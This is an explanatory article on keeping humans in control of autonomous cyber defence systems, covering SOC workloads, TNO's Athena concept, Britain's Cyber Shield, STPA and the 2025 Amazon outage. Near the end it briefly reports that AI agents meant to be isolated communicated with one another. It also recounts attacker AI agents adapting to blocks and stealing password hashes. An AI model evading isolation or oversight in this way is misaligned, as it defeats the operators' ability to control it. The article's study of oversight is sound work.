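# Human control of autonomous cyber security systems

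## What an autonomous cyber security system does

An autonomous cyber security system detects attacks on an organisation's computers and networks and acts against them without waiting for a person. It can reset a password, cut a laptop off from the network or take a server out of service, at any hour and within seconds. At full scale, such a system includes people as well as many subsystems that different companies own and run. The Dutch research institute TNO described a concept for such a system in October 2023. It argued that defenders may come to depend on such systems once attackers use software that carries out whole attacks by itself.

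Human control is the difficult part. Organisations want autonomy because their staff cannot keep up with attacks, but those same staff will struggle to check a system that can. Somebody still has to check it, because a company loses the same working day whether a criminal or its own security software takes its servers offline.

### From sensor to response

An autonomous cyber security system would mostly take over work now done in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and facility that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by a US training institute, reports that the typical SOC has ten full-time staff and that 79 per cent of SOCs run day and night. Ten people working ordinary weeks can keep about two on duty at any time.

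The work starts with sensors. Programs on laptops and servers record what software runs there, other tools watch network traffic, and servers log who signs in. Detection rules check these records, and a match, such as fifty wrong passwords in a minute, produces an alert. A central platform called a SIEM (security information and event management) gathers the alerts and lets analysts search the records around them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts as working in tiers. Tier 1 does triage, closing each alert or passing it up. Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders who set off no alert. Once analysts believe an attack is real, they usually begin with containment, which means cutting off a machine, an account or a network to stop the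 attacker from spreading. Cleaning and restoring the systems come afterwards.

An attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, shows how quickly events can move. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs it from the SOC's records. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker who had been trying various machines since the day before found a badly configured database server and connected to it. Two minutes later the attacker was downloading files to the server, and then used it to scan at least 250 outside machines and attempt 1,069 log-ins. More than a thousand alerts followed, nearly all of them about the scanning and the log-ins. Analysts blocked the server's connections, confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related servers.

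Between 2018 and 2022 the centre's network monitor produced 115 million alerts, from 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. About 0.01 per cent related to successful attacks. At least 27 per cent recorded failed attempts, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report in *99% False Positives* that 21 security practitioners also attributed most of their false positives (alerts about an attack that is not taking place) to benign triggers. A more accurate sensor would not help much, because its data does not include the legitimate explanation, for example that the finance department always copies its files on the last day of the month.

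The centre's network is unusually open, and Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from laptops and servers, so alert counts at other SOCs will differ. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day. That is far fewer than at the centre, yet two-thirds of SOC teams still cannot keep up.

### Volume, speed and staff

Because real attacks are rare, even a good filter can pass on mostly false alarms. Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a day, ten of which belong to a real attack. If a filter catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless alerts, analysts still have about 1,010 alerts to review, about 1,000 of them harmless. Ndichu and colleagues count this base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue. Tired analysts skim by severity label or suppress whole classes of alert, so they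 can miss a careful attacker whose activity appears only in the alerts they skip.

Some attackers have also become faster. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells automated defences, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move on from the first machine they entered, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and its hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But in the same investigations, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and spies stayed for a median of 122 days. Ten minutes of human deliberation make little difference against a spy who has been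 inside for months. The argument from speed therefore applies mainly to ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

Practitioners in the 2026 SANS survey named a lack of skilled people more often than any other problem, though only 14 per cent did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Security executives ranked poor visibility across the organisation above staffing (SANS, 2026). ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people by a professional association, points to a shortage of skills more than of headcount. Some 59 per cent of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs, most often in AI. A third (33 per cent) said their organisation lacked the budget to staff its teams adequately,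 and a quarter said it was turning to AI and automation to cope. An autonomous system may therefore ease the shortage of staff but worsen the shortage of AI skills, as TNO concedes.

### Automation and autonomy

SOCs have automated parts of this work for years. In 2020 the Illinois centre installed a router that immediately blocks the addresses behind certain alerts, without human involvement. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes current security automation as hard-coded and fixed in purpose, and contrasts it with agents that make a sequence of decisions, taking changes in the network into account as they go.

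*Checkmate, cyber security?*, a 2023 TNO position paper by Bosch, Fransen and colleagues, defines autonomy as a system's ability to perform certain security tasks "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". The operator is the person who supervises the system and can direct, stop or correct it. Without that interaction, the system's actions follow from its design and sensor data rather than from what a person decides at the time. In *The future of cyber security* (2023), an article that accompanied the paper, TNO's market director Berry Vetjens adds that autonomy goes a step further than automation because machines gradually take over people's assessments as well as their actions.

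By the wording of the 2023 definition, the Illinois router might pass as autonomous. Two years later Ali and Fransen (2025), in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, also from TNO, set a stricter test. An autonomous system needs four capabilities, and must exercise all of them without human intervention:

- **Awareness:** it keeps a current picture of its own state and its surroundings.
- **Decision making:** it weighs several courses of action, meaning possible responses to an attack, and picks one.
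- **Actuation:** it carries out its choice.
- **Adaptation:** it learns from the results and changes its later behaviour.

The router acts, but it does not weigh options or learn. When Ali and Fransen applied the test to published accounts of 54 working systems, fewer than half showed all four capabilities. The systems ranged from greenhouse reflectors to coal-fired boilers, so the result is evidence of how loosely engineers use the word "autonomous", but hardly of how advanced security products are. Some of the safety-critical systems lacked adaptation, reflecting a concern that learning during operation could bring unacceptable risks. A lack of adaptation changes the need for human control less than one might expect, though, because a system that never learns can still shut down a company's servers.

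Ali and Fransen class a system that understands and decides but neither acts nor adapts as a decision-support tool. That distinction is hard to maintain in a SOC. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied AI agents that do first-line triage. The agent receives one alert, chooses which records to search, and closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. It does not act on any machine on the network, but a closed alert may never be reviewed, so closing it has consequences that no person has approved. The researchers replayed the records of a four-day attack and gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts. Every design missed at least 40.4 per cent of the alerts that belonged to the attack, often because the agent treated empty search results as proof that there was nothing to find and closed the alert. The researchers'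 own design, in which separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and judge the dispute, missed 3.1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the test was rather easy because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning, and only two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges.

Ali and Fransen set two preconditions for using an autonomous system: the task must call for behaviour that changes with the situation, and the environment must vary in ways nobody can fully predict. If either is missing, a script does the job with less complexity and is easier to understand. For example, a script can block a known malicious address, but an autonomous system is better suited to containing an intruder in a network that changes every month.

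### An attack on an energy company

Bosch and colleagues illustrate their concept with a ransomware attack on a large energy company. The attackers have tricked an employee into giving up a user name and password and used them to get into the network, where they look for data to steal and machines to lock. If they succeed, customers may lose their energy supply. Suppose the company's security system can respond in four ways.

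| Response | What the attacker loses | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the account | The stolen password | One employee has to prove who they are and sign in again |
| Isolate a laptop | The machine the attack runs from | One employee cannot work |
| Isolate a file server | The shared files, and a base for spreading | Whole departments lose their documents |
| Cut the link between the office network and the plant's control network | The route to the machinery | Plant staff lose the data and remote access that use the link, and supply may suffer |

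The action in the first row can already be automated. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product, on general sale since July, for autonomously containing hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The decision in the last row is much more serious, and a good engineer might want to phone the plant before making it.

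TNO uses the MAPE-K loop, a control cycle from IBM's work on self-managing computer systems, to describe how a system gets from the first sign of trouble to one of these responses. MAPE stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and K for the shared knowledge that supports all four steps.

*Monitor.* The sensors detect that an employee's account has signed in from an unfamiliar place and that the employee's laptop is opening hundreds of files on a server.

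*Analyse.* The system gathers more data, assesses the threat, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and estimates what the business could lose. Bosch and colleagues require detection to be "actionable", so the system has to confirm that the strange sign-in is an attack and not an employee signing in on holiday.

*Plan.* The system generates courses of action and compares how well each would work against the attacker and how much each would disrupt the business. Resetting the account causes little disruption, but it does nothing about malicious software already on the laptop. The first course of action may only collect more information, so that the next one targets the right machine.

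In the *execute* step, the system carries out the chosen response. The cycle then starts again, because a person or a system has to check whether the containment worked. In later rounds, the system removes the attacker's software, fixes the vulnerability and restores the machines from back-ups.

*Knowledge*, which outsiders tend to overlook, holds the inventory of machines, the map of the network and a model of which business processes depend on which systems. If nobody has recorded that the file server also holds the plant's maintenance schedule, the planning step will underestimate the disruption from isolating it, and nothing later in the loop will correct the mistake. Such gaps are common where office systems connect to industrial machinery. Infosecurity Magazine reports that only 45 per cent of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey monitored industrial equipment and connected devices at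 least partly through their SOC.

The capabilities Ali and Fransen describe fit the same cycle. Awareness corresponds to monitoring and knowledge, decision making to analysis and planning, and actuation to execution, while adaptation involves the whole cycle.

### Athena

TNO's concept, Athena, covers far more than the response to a single attack. Bosch and colleagues organise it around the five functions that then made up the cyber security framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

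Under *identify* and *protect*, Athena keeps inventories of every device and its software, finds and patches weaknesses, and monitors who has access to what. It also lists its own "actuators", the controls it can operate during an attack, and checks whether it has enough of them to respond without seriously harming the business. Under *detect*, it correlates data from its sensors with outside intelligence about attackers. *Respond* and *recover* follow the loop described above. Legal and technical constraints keep nearly all of this inside the organisation's own network, since striking back at an attacker's server could damage a third party.

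TNO added two functions that run across the other five. In the first, *orientation*, Athena learns before any attack what the network looks like, how it serves the business, and how it connects to suppliers and customers. Bosch and colleagues also include the continuous training of operators here, so that people "ultimately maintain control". In the second, *learning and sharing*, Athena learns from its own actions and their side effects, probably under some human supervision, and exchanges lessons with trusted Athenas elsewhere, including which courses of action worked. The paper does not explore how this second function makes the operator's job harder. Because the system keeps learning, partly from other companies' incidents, it may behave differently a few months after its operators trained on it.

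Parts of an autonomous cyber security system have existed for some time, but nobody has built a complete one. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for machines that find, exploit and patch software flaws by themselves. The winner, Mayhem, did so on a simplified operating system built for the contest.

Bosch and colleagues view Athena as a socio-technical system, meaning that its results depend on both its technology and the people, roles and rules around it. They also write that "effective human-machine interaction and control is a critical design factor", but do not argue for this claim there. Later, they ask that operators be able to understand how the system reached a decision, and they recommend borrowing lessons on human control from other fields, including autonomous weapons.

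### In, on, out of and before the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in such a system by its position relative to the control loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system proposes each action, such as isolating the file server, and waits for a person to approve it. With a human *on* the loop, the system isolates the server while a person watches and can step in. A human *out of* the loop takes no part while the system operates. A human *before* the loop shapes the system only in advance, for instance by writing the policy on which servers it may isolate and on what evidence. The same system can have a human before the loop during its design and out of the loop during an attack.

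One company can use several positions at once, for example by letting the system reset accounts without supervision but requiring approval before it touches the plant link. Bosch and colleagues say that the number of false positives must fall to nearly zero before people are taken out. Current results are some way off. Based on the figures that Tsegai and colleagues report, their best design wrongly escalated roughly one harmless alert in a hundred. That is a fine result if an analyst reviews each escalation. If each escalation isolated a machine instead, the same error rate at 100,000 alerts a day would needlessly cut off machines about a thousand times daily.

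TNO's position paper and the accompanying article, published the same month, differ on the role people should have. The paper makes meaningful human control a key requirement, which roughly means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that its actions can be traced to people who understand the system and their responsibility for it. The paper also proposes variable autonomy, which lets the system's freedom to act increase or decrease during operation, and proposes that operators be able to intervene at "probably each stage". In the article, Vetjens, one of the paper's eight authors, calls humans "a complicating factor" in the race against attackers and says that "human in the loop" is giving way to "human before the loop".

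The two positions are partly compatible. NATO's definition, which Ali and Fransen quote, describes an autonomous system as one that does not depend on human oversight, but adds that oversight may still be present. People who write good policies control what a machine does later, much as IBM imagined operators who set general rules and let the system run itself. But a person who acts only in advance cannot intervene during an attack. The energy company can decide beforehand that the system may reset accounts and isolate laptops. Whether the system should cut the plant off at four in the morning depends on the load on the grid, the weather, and whether an engineer is halfway through a repair over the remote link, and no policy writer will have anticipated all of these circumstances.

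## Many systems, many owners, and people among the parts

Manufacturers often service their machinery remotely, so an engineer repairing an energy company's plant may not work for that company. The security system that would cut the engineer's connection may belong to yet another firm. Bosch and colleagues leave open whether Athena would run in the organisation's own network, partly in a commercial cloud, partly at a trusted partner, or entirely as a managed service. Every option except the first puts another company between the operators and the system they may need to stop. Those options also make control depend on a working connection, and the paper recommends spare communication lines to critical sensors and processes.

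### Systems of systems

Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, observed that the term was common but had no settled meaning, and proposed a definition that engineers still use. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Systems of Systems* (2019) gives the definition's two criteria, operational independence and managerial independence. Operational independence means that each part serves a valid purpose of its own and would continue to do so if the whole were taken apart. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, takes managerial independence to mean that separate organisations manage the parts under their own policies and rules.

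The second criterion does not depend on size. A company with ten thousand laptops and a single IT department does not meet it, but a much smaller company does if it buys its sign-in service from a cloud provider and leaves its turbines to the manufacturer. The cloud provider has thousands of other customers and decides alone when to change its software.

Maier sorted systems of systems into three classes, and engineers working on US defence systems later added a fourth. ISO (2019) adopted all four in an international standard, and IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* ranks them by how much central authority they have. In a *directed* system of systems, a central manager runs the parts, though each could still work alone. A holding company that commands its subsidiaries' security teams comes close to this. An *acknowledged* one has agreed objectives and a coordinator with limited authority, as when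 government departments follow a common security programme but answer to their own ministers. In a *collaborative* one, the owners coordinate voluntarily, as banks do when they exchange warnings about attackers. A *virtual* one has no central authority. Email providers that use one another's blocklists form something like it, and their separate decisions can shut a legitimate sender out of much of the world's email without anyone intending that result.

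For human control, the type matters mainly because it determines how much one person can stop. One person can halt an entire directed system of systems, but in a collaborative one they can halt only their own part and ask the others to halt theirs. Maier thought "collaborative systems" would have been a better name for the whole group, and he warned designers against putting a system in the wrong class. A control room built for a directed system would give false reassurance in a collaborative one, because many of its controls would not work.

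IEEE also lists evolutionary development and emergent behaviour as characteristics of these systems. Evolutionary development means that the parts change at different times, so the combination that operators trained on in March may no longer exist in June. Emergent behaviour means that the whole system does things that none of its parts does alone.

### Coal miners and control rooms

People are also parts of these systems. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, a reference work for systems engineers, notes that engineering at this scale has to consider "socio-technical" phenomena. The idea goes back to *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), in which Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied what happened when British coal mines introduced mechanical cutters and conveyors.

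Before mechanisation, miners worked in pairs or small groups on a short stretch of coal. They did the whole job themselves, chose their workmates and set their own pace. The longwall method divided about forty men into three shifts on a single face of nearly 200 yards. One shift cut the coal, the next moved the conveyor forward and the third shovelled the coal out. Each trade had its own task and pay. If the cutters left an uneven floor, the men on a later shift could not finish, and the next day's cycle started late. The men who suffered from a mistake never met those who had made it, and nobody underground was responsible for the whole cycle. Trist and Bamforth linked the method to strain, absence and low output, even though the machines worked as their makers had promised.

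Their evidence came from long contact with a small number of miners, which is a weak basis for a general theory, but later Tavistock research in Durham supported the theory. Some teams there shared all the tasks and a common wage, and they had less absence and higher output than other teams on similar coal faces. The mines could therefore choose how to organise work with the technology. This research led to the term socio-technical system and the principle that designers should shape the technical and social parts together instead of fitting people around a finished machine.

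Like the men on the last shift, the energy company's plant staff live with the consequences of a disconnection that somebody else's software made, perhaps without knowing that it was deliberate. A better screen in the SOC will not help them. While the system is being designed, somebody has to decide who tells the plant and who has the authority to restore the connection.

### Cyber Shield

Britain is planning a system with far more owners than one energy company has. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for a national cyber defence run by AI agents. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that it would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, and that GCHQ aimed to have it working within five years. On 7 July the National Cyber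 Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, published an outline under the name Cyber Shield. The outline had no timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

The plan pairs red agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses as a hired attacker would, with blue agents, which defend those systems in real time. Whether blue agents need red agents was an open question in 2023, and *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) recommended finding out. Red agents also create a control problem. A probe that crashes an ageing controller at the plant does the same damage as a hostile one, and a blue agent at a connected company may mistake the probe for an attack.

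SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists six capabilities that the system would need:

- **Reliable and explainable AI:** owners have to trust the agents enough to let them make significant changes to live systems.
- **Federated agents:** agents with different owners must be able to identify, trust and communicate with one another.
- **Vulnerability discovery and mitigation:** agents find weaknesses and deal with them faster than people could.
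- **Coordinated detection and response:** agents in one organisation use what agents elsewhere have learned to detect and contain an intruder.
- **National-level scanning:** automated tools check the internet addresses of critical British organisations for exposed weaknesses.
- **National-level mitigation:** automated workflows block known malicious domains and networks across the country.

Very little of this exists. The Record reports that automated scanning of British networks already happens in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC accepts that some of the functions need significant progress in research. The government has also tried frontier AI in its own defences. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that, by October, two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities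 across government systems. That is encouraging for the third function, but it is hardly evidence for the second and fourth, which depend on agents from separate organisations working together.

Security companies welcomed the Cyber Shield plan but doubted that it would work. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), Michael Adjei of Illumio argues that old equipment and slow patching will keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, and that public bodies may struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks what will happen to the findings of a huge vulnerability scanner if nobody has time to act on them. Pete Luban of AttackIQ expects the hardest part to be getting government and private companies to share intelligence that each can trust.

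Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, thinks the plan addresses the wrong problems. He says the organisations breached today mostly have weak passwords, poorly enforced sign-in checks and badly configured systems, and that many of these are failures of process that an AI agent would not flag. All four men work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in what governments buy. Jepson's point is still a good one because, as in the coal miners' case, new machinery does not fix the organisation around it. SecurityWeek replies that remedies for today's weaknesses already exist, whereas Cyber Shield prepares for future attacks. The NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack carry out a complete intrusion in real-world systems.

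### Who may order, and who may stop

Cyber Shield does not fit neatly into any of the four types. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that work under the control and authority of their owners, which suggests a collaborative system. But Computer Weekly describes them as running national operations on behalf of the UK *or* under individual organisations' authority, within parameters that owners, government bodies or regulators set. If the NCSC itself operated the national blocking of domains, that part would be close to a directed system. The plan as a whole is probably best described as acknowledged, because it has a common objective and a coordinator but the owners keep most of the authority.

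The difference matters when an action crosses from one organisation to another. Suppose a blue agent at a hospital wrongly concludes that a cloud provider's addresses belong to an attacker, and shares the warning. Agents at the energy company and at fifty other organisations block the addresses. The firm that services the plant's turbines uses the same provider, so its engineers lose their connection. The hospital can withdraw its warning, but that may not undo the blocks. The energy company's operators can lift only their own block. The turbine firm, which suffers the harm, can only make telephone calls. If the NCSC had imposed the block centrally, one decision could lift it everywhere, but the people making that decision would know less about any particular turbine.

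None of the six functions gives one organisation a way to stop another's agent. In March 2026, ministers could not order a company to act against such a threat either. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* explains how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. The Secretary of State could direct a regulated organisation, such as an energy supplier or a provider of managed IT services, to take or avoid specified actions within a set time. The threat would have to endanger national security, the direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister would normally have to consult the organisation first. A company that refused could face a penalty of £17 million or 10 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* adds that ministers could use the power to have high-risk systems isolated, which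 is the most drastic action available to the energy company.

The Bill was still in progress in October. If it became law, it would give ministers power over organisations, but each organisation would still have to turn an order into instructions for its own agents. Consultation and a proportionality test take time, so they are of little use when two agents are undoing each other's work every few seconds. Lohn and colleagues recommended setting thresholds for authorising autonomous defence agents. Where there are several owners, those thresholds also need to specify whose authorisation counts.

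### When every part works as specified

A system can cause harm even when none of its parts fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software interpreted the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors produced the signals engineers expected, and the software responded as its requirements specified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats such accidents as failures of control. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), she and John Thomas describe a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an interruption of the energy supply. They then draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives each command, who or what receives it, and what feedback comes back. Next they ask when each command would be dangerous,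 and finally how that could happen.

A command can be dangerous in four ways, as the energy company's most serious response, cutting the plant link, shows. The security system may fail to cut the link while an attacker is crossing it. It may cut the link while an engineer depends on it. It may cut the link at the wrong moment, either after the attacker has reached the machinery or before plant staff have taken over by hand. Or it may leave the link cut for too long, so that the plant runs without data it needs.

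The company's control structure could look like this, from the people who set the rules down to the machines, with outside parties at the end.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security managers | Rules on what the system may isolate, and on what evidence | Incident reviews | *Late:* the plant has changed since the last review |
| SOC operators | Approve, stop or reverse an action | Alerts, reasons and status | *Late:* the link is already down when the alert appears |
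| Autonomous security system | Reset an account, isolate a machine, cut the plant link | Sensor data | *Missing:* no sensor records that a repair is under way |
| Plant control room | Start, stop and adjust machinery | Readings and alarms | *Missing:* staff see a lost connection but no reason for it |
| Network supplier's software | Restore failed connections | State of each connection | *Contradictory:* it reopens what the security system has closed |
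| Grid operator | Ask the plant for more or less output | Output figures | *Contradictory:* it asks for more output just as the plant loses remote support |
| Agents at other organisations | Send warnings and addresses to block | Reports of what the company did | *Late:* a correction arrives long after the false warning |

Suppose the engineer signs in from a hotel at four in the morning and starts changing the settings of a cooling pump. The security system detects an unfamiliar location, an odd hour and changes to industrial equipment. Its policy allows it to cut the link on such evidence, and it does. The network supplier's software detects the broken connection and restores it, as the contract requires. The security system treats the reconnection as a sign that the attacker is still active and cuts the link again. The operator in the SOC sees a series of successful containments. Control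 room staff see the connection repeatedly drop and return, and they call the network supplier. Meanwhile, the pump is running with half of its new settings. Every program and person has followed the rules, and testing any one of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

Leveson explains such cases by pointing out that each controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and that model can be wrong. The security system's model is the shared knowledge in its MAPE-K loop. The supplier's software has a different model, in which a closed connection is always a fault. Either company could prevent the conflict by adding feedback that marks when someone has closed the link on purpose. But they would have to discover the need for it together, because neither owns the whole system.

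STPA identifies dangerous situations but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so in a large system it can find more of them than anyone has time to fix. It also depends on the diagram being complete. In August 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. An analyst who diagrammed those agents from their design would have missed that connection.

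### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Automated processes also interfered with each other in October 2025 at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. The software that failed managed ordinary infrastructure, not security, and there was no attacker. People had to restore the service. Amazon published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

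DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses to contact. Amazon had automated updates to these entries because the machines behind them change constantly. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, wrote the plans into the directory. The copies ran independently in separate locations so the work could continue if one failed. Before writing a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the one in force.

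Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor checked its plan but was unusually slow to write it. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them and began a routine clean-up of very old ones. As the clean-up began, the slow Enactor wrote its old plan over the newer one, relying on a check that was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just come into force, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the region from the directory. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped all the Enactors from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage.

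Amazon calls the cause a latent race condition, a hidden flaw that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Each program carried out its own instructions, but the flaw was in the timing between them, so testing either one alone would probably have missed it. It is still reasonable to call this a bug and say that the system did not work as specified.

The database began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced the problem to the directory by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by hand at 2:25 a.m. But the software that manages the servers Amazon rents out had lost contact with many of its machines, and it fell further behind when it tried to reconnect to all of them at once. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected parts of the software.

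In the morning a third automated process made matters worse. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, test those servers and take unhealthy ones out of service. New servers were failing the tests because their network settings had not arrived yet, though the machines themselves were healthy. The results kept switching between failure and success, so the automation kept removing capacity and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which returned the healthy capacity to service.

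Much of this applies to autonomous security. Containment also involves a delay between checking the evidence and acting on it. If a command to isolate a server is slow to arrive, the evidence that justified it at 03:42 may be out of date, and a second subsystem may already have restored the server. Running multiple Enactors protected Amazon against the failure of one but also made it possible for two to conflict, and a security system with several responders would run the same risk. Recovery tools can fail along with the system they are meant to repair, as some of Amazon's internal tools did until engineers restored the tools' access to the database.

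The Amazon case was also easier to handle than an attack in other ways. Nobody was hiding from Amazon's engineers or trying to trigger the next failure, and once the engineers found the empty directory entry, they knew it was wrong. But an operator who finds a server isolated has to work out whether the isolation is the problem or a response to one. Amazon also owned every program involved, and afterwards it switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw. The energy company's operators could switch off their own security system, but they would need the network supplier's agreement to switch off the software that keeps reopening the link.

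## The case for acting without human approval

Amazon's engineers needed 50 minutes to trace their outage to the directory, and nobody was working against them. Criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move on from the first machine. Supporters of autonomous security start from this mismatch, and their argument has four premises:

1. Attacks move faster than people can decide.
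2. Skilled people are scarce, or out of reach when an attack comes.
3. Waiting costs more than a wrong action.
4. The machine is right often enough.

If all four hold, a system that asks permission before each action does more harm than one that acts without asking, so the approval step should be removed. This is an argument against a human in the loop, but it is compatible with having a human who watches the system and can step in.

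### From the battlefield to the office

The most forceful case comes from a NATO research group that began work in 2016 on the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defence Agent (AICA), software that would run on a military computer or vehicle, find hostile software there, plan a response and carry it out. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) give three reasons why such agents must work mostly by themselves in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*: human experts will always be scarce on the battlefield, human reactions will be too slow, and the connection to experts elsewhere may be poor or missing. Without these agents, they write, NATO's command networks "will not survive an encounter with a determined, technically sophisticated enemy".

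Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, extends the argument to civilian machines and calls autonomy "a necessity, not luxury". If criminals take control of a car travelling at high speed, the response has to come within seconds, and no security expert is on board. A remote monitoring centre may not be able to help either, because sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking the car's communications. Faking them is worse because staff at the centre would see a car working normally.

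TNO makes the case more cautiously for ordinary organisations. Bosch and colleagues compare security staff to Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. In 2023 they expected attackers to launch fully autonomous attacks at scale within five years, after which a system like Athena "might become the only way to fend off AI-attackers".

Neither group wanted to remove people altogether. An AICA agent could call on a human supervisor to avoid a wrong decision, and Kott asks for a clear procedure for passing responsibility between the agent and a remote centre. In the 2018 paper, Theron and colleagues also limit their argument to some military systems. They say systems in combat, such as weapons and battlefield communications, require autonomous agents, while SOCs would keep watch over less important connected systems, including office networks. An energy company's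 office network looks much more like these less important systems, so a company that cites the NATO group in support of full autonomy needs further arguments. By 2023 Kott had gone further, writing that autonomous defenders must replace human-based defence as computerised systems multiply.

### How fast attacks move

Most figures on the speed of attacks come from companies that sell faster defences. CrowdStrike (2026) calls the 29 minutes the average "breakout time" and describes it as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. Sophos, another vendor, measured how long intruders took to reach a more valuable target, the Active Directory server, which manages the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. They took 3.4 hours, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026). Sophos also found that the median intruder's stay had fallen to three days, while Mandiant's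 figure had risen to 14. The two firms investigate different customers, and Sophos attributes the fall partly to quicker defenders, so neither number describes a typical attack everywhere.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) recounts CrowdStrike's reconstruction of an intrusion in Argentina, which shows how quickly an AI agent can act. After a security control blocked its first attempt inside a healthcare organisation's network, the agent changed tactics 29 seconds later and targeted the domain controller, the server that checks log-ins for the whole network. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can sometimes use without unscrambling them. One agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. The attacker behind them compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations.

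Seventeen minutes is enough time for an analyst on duty to answer a request for approval, but not for one who is asleep. The case is one of four that CrowdStrike described in its October 2026 report, and the company could observe the agents because each attacker had left the tools in open directories. More careful attackers may be slower or faster. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure.

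Britain's NCSC, which has no product to sell, gives a more mixed assessment. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this increase since September. The attackers' AI tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect, and the NCSC says good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Rapid7, a vendor, reported in October that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked.

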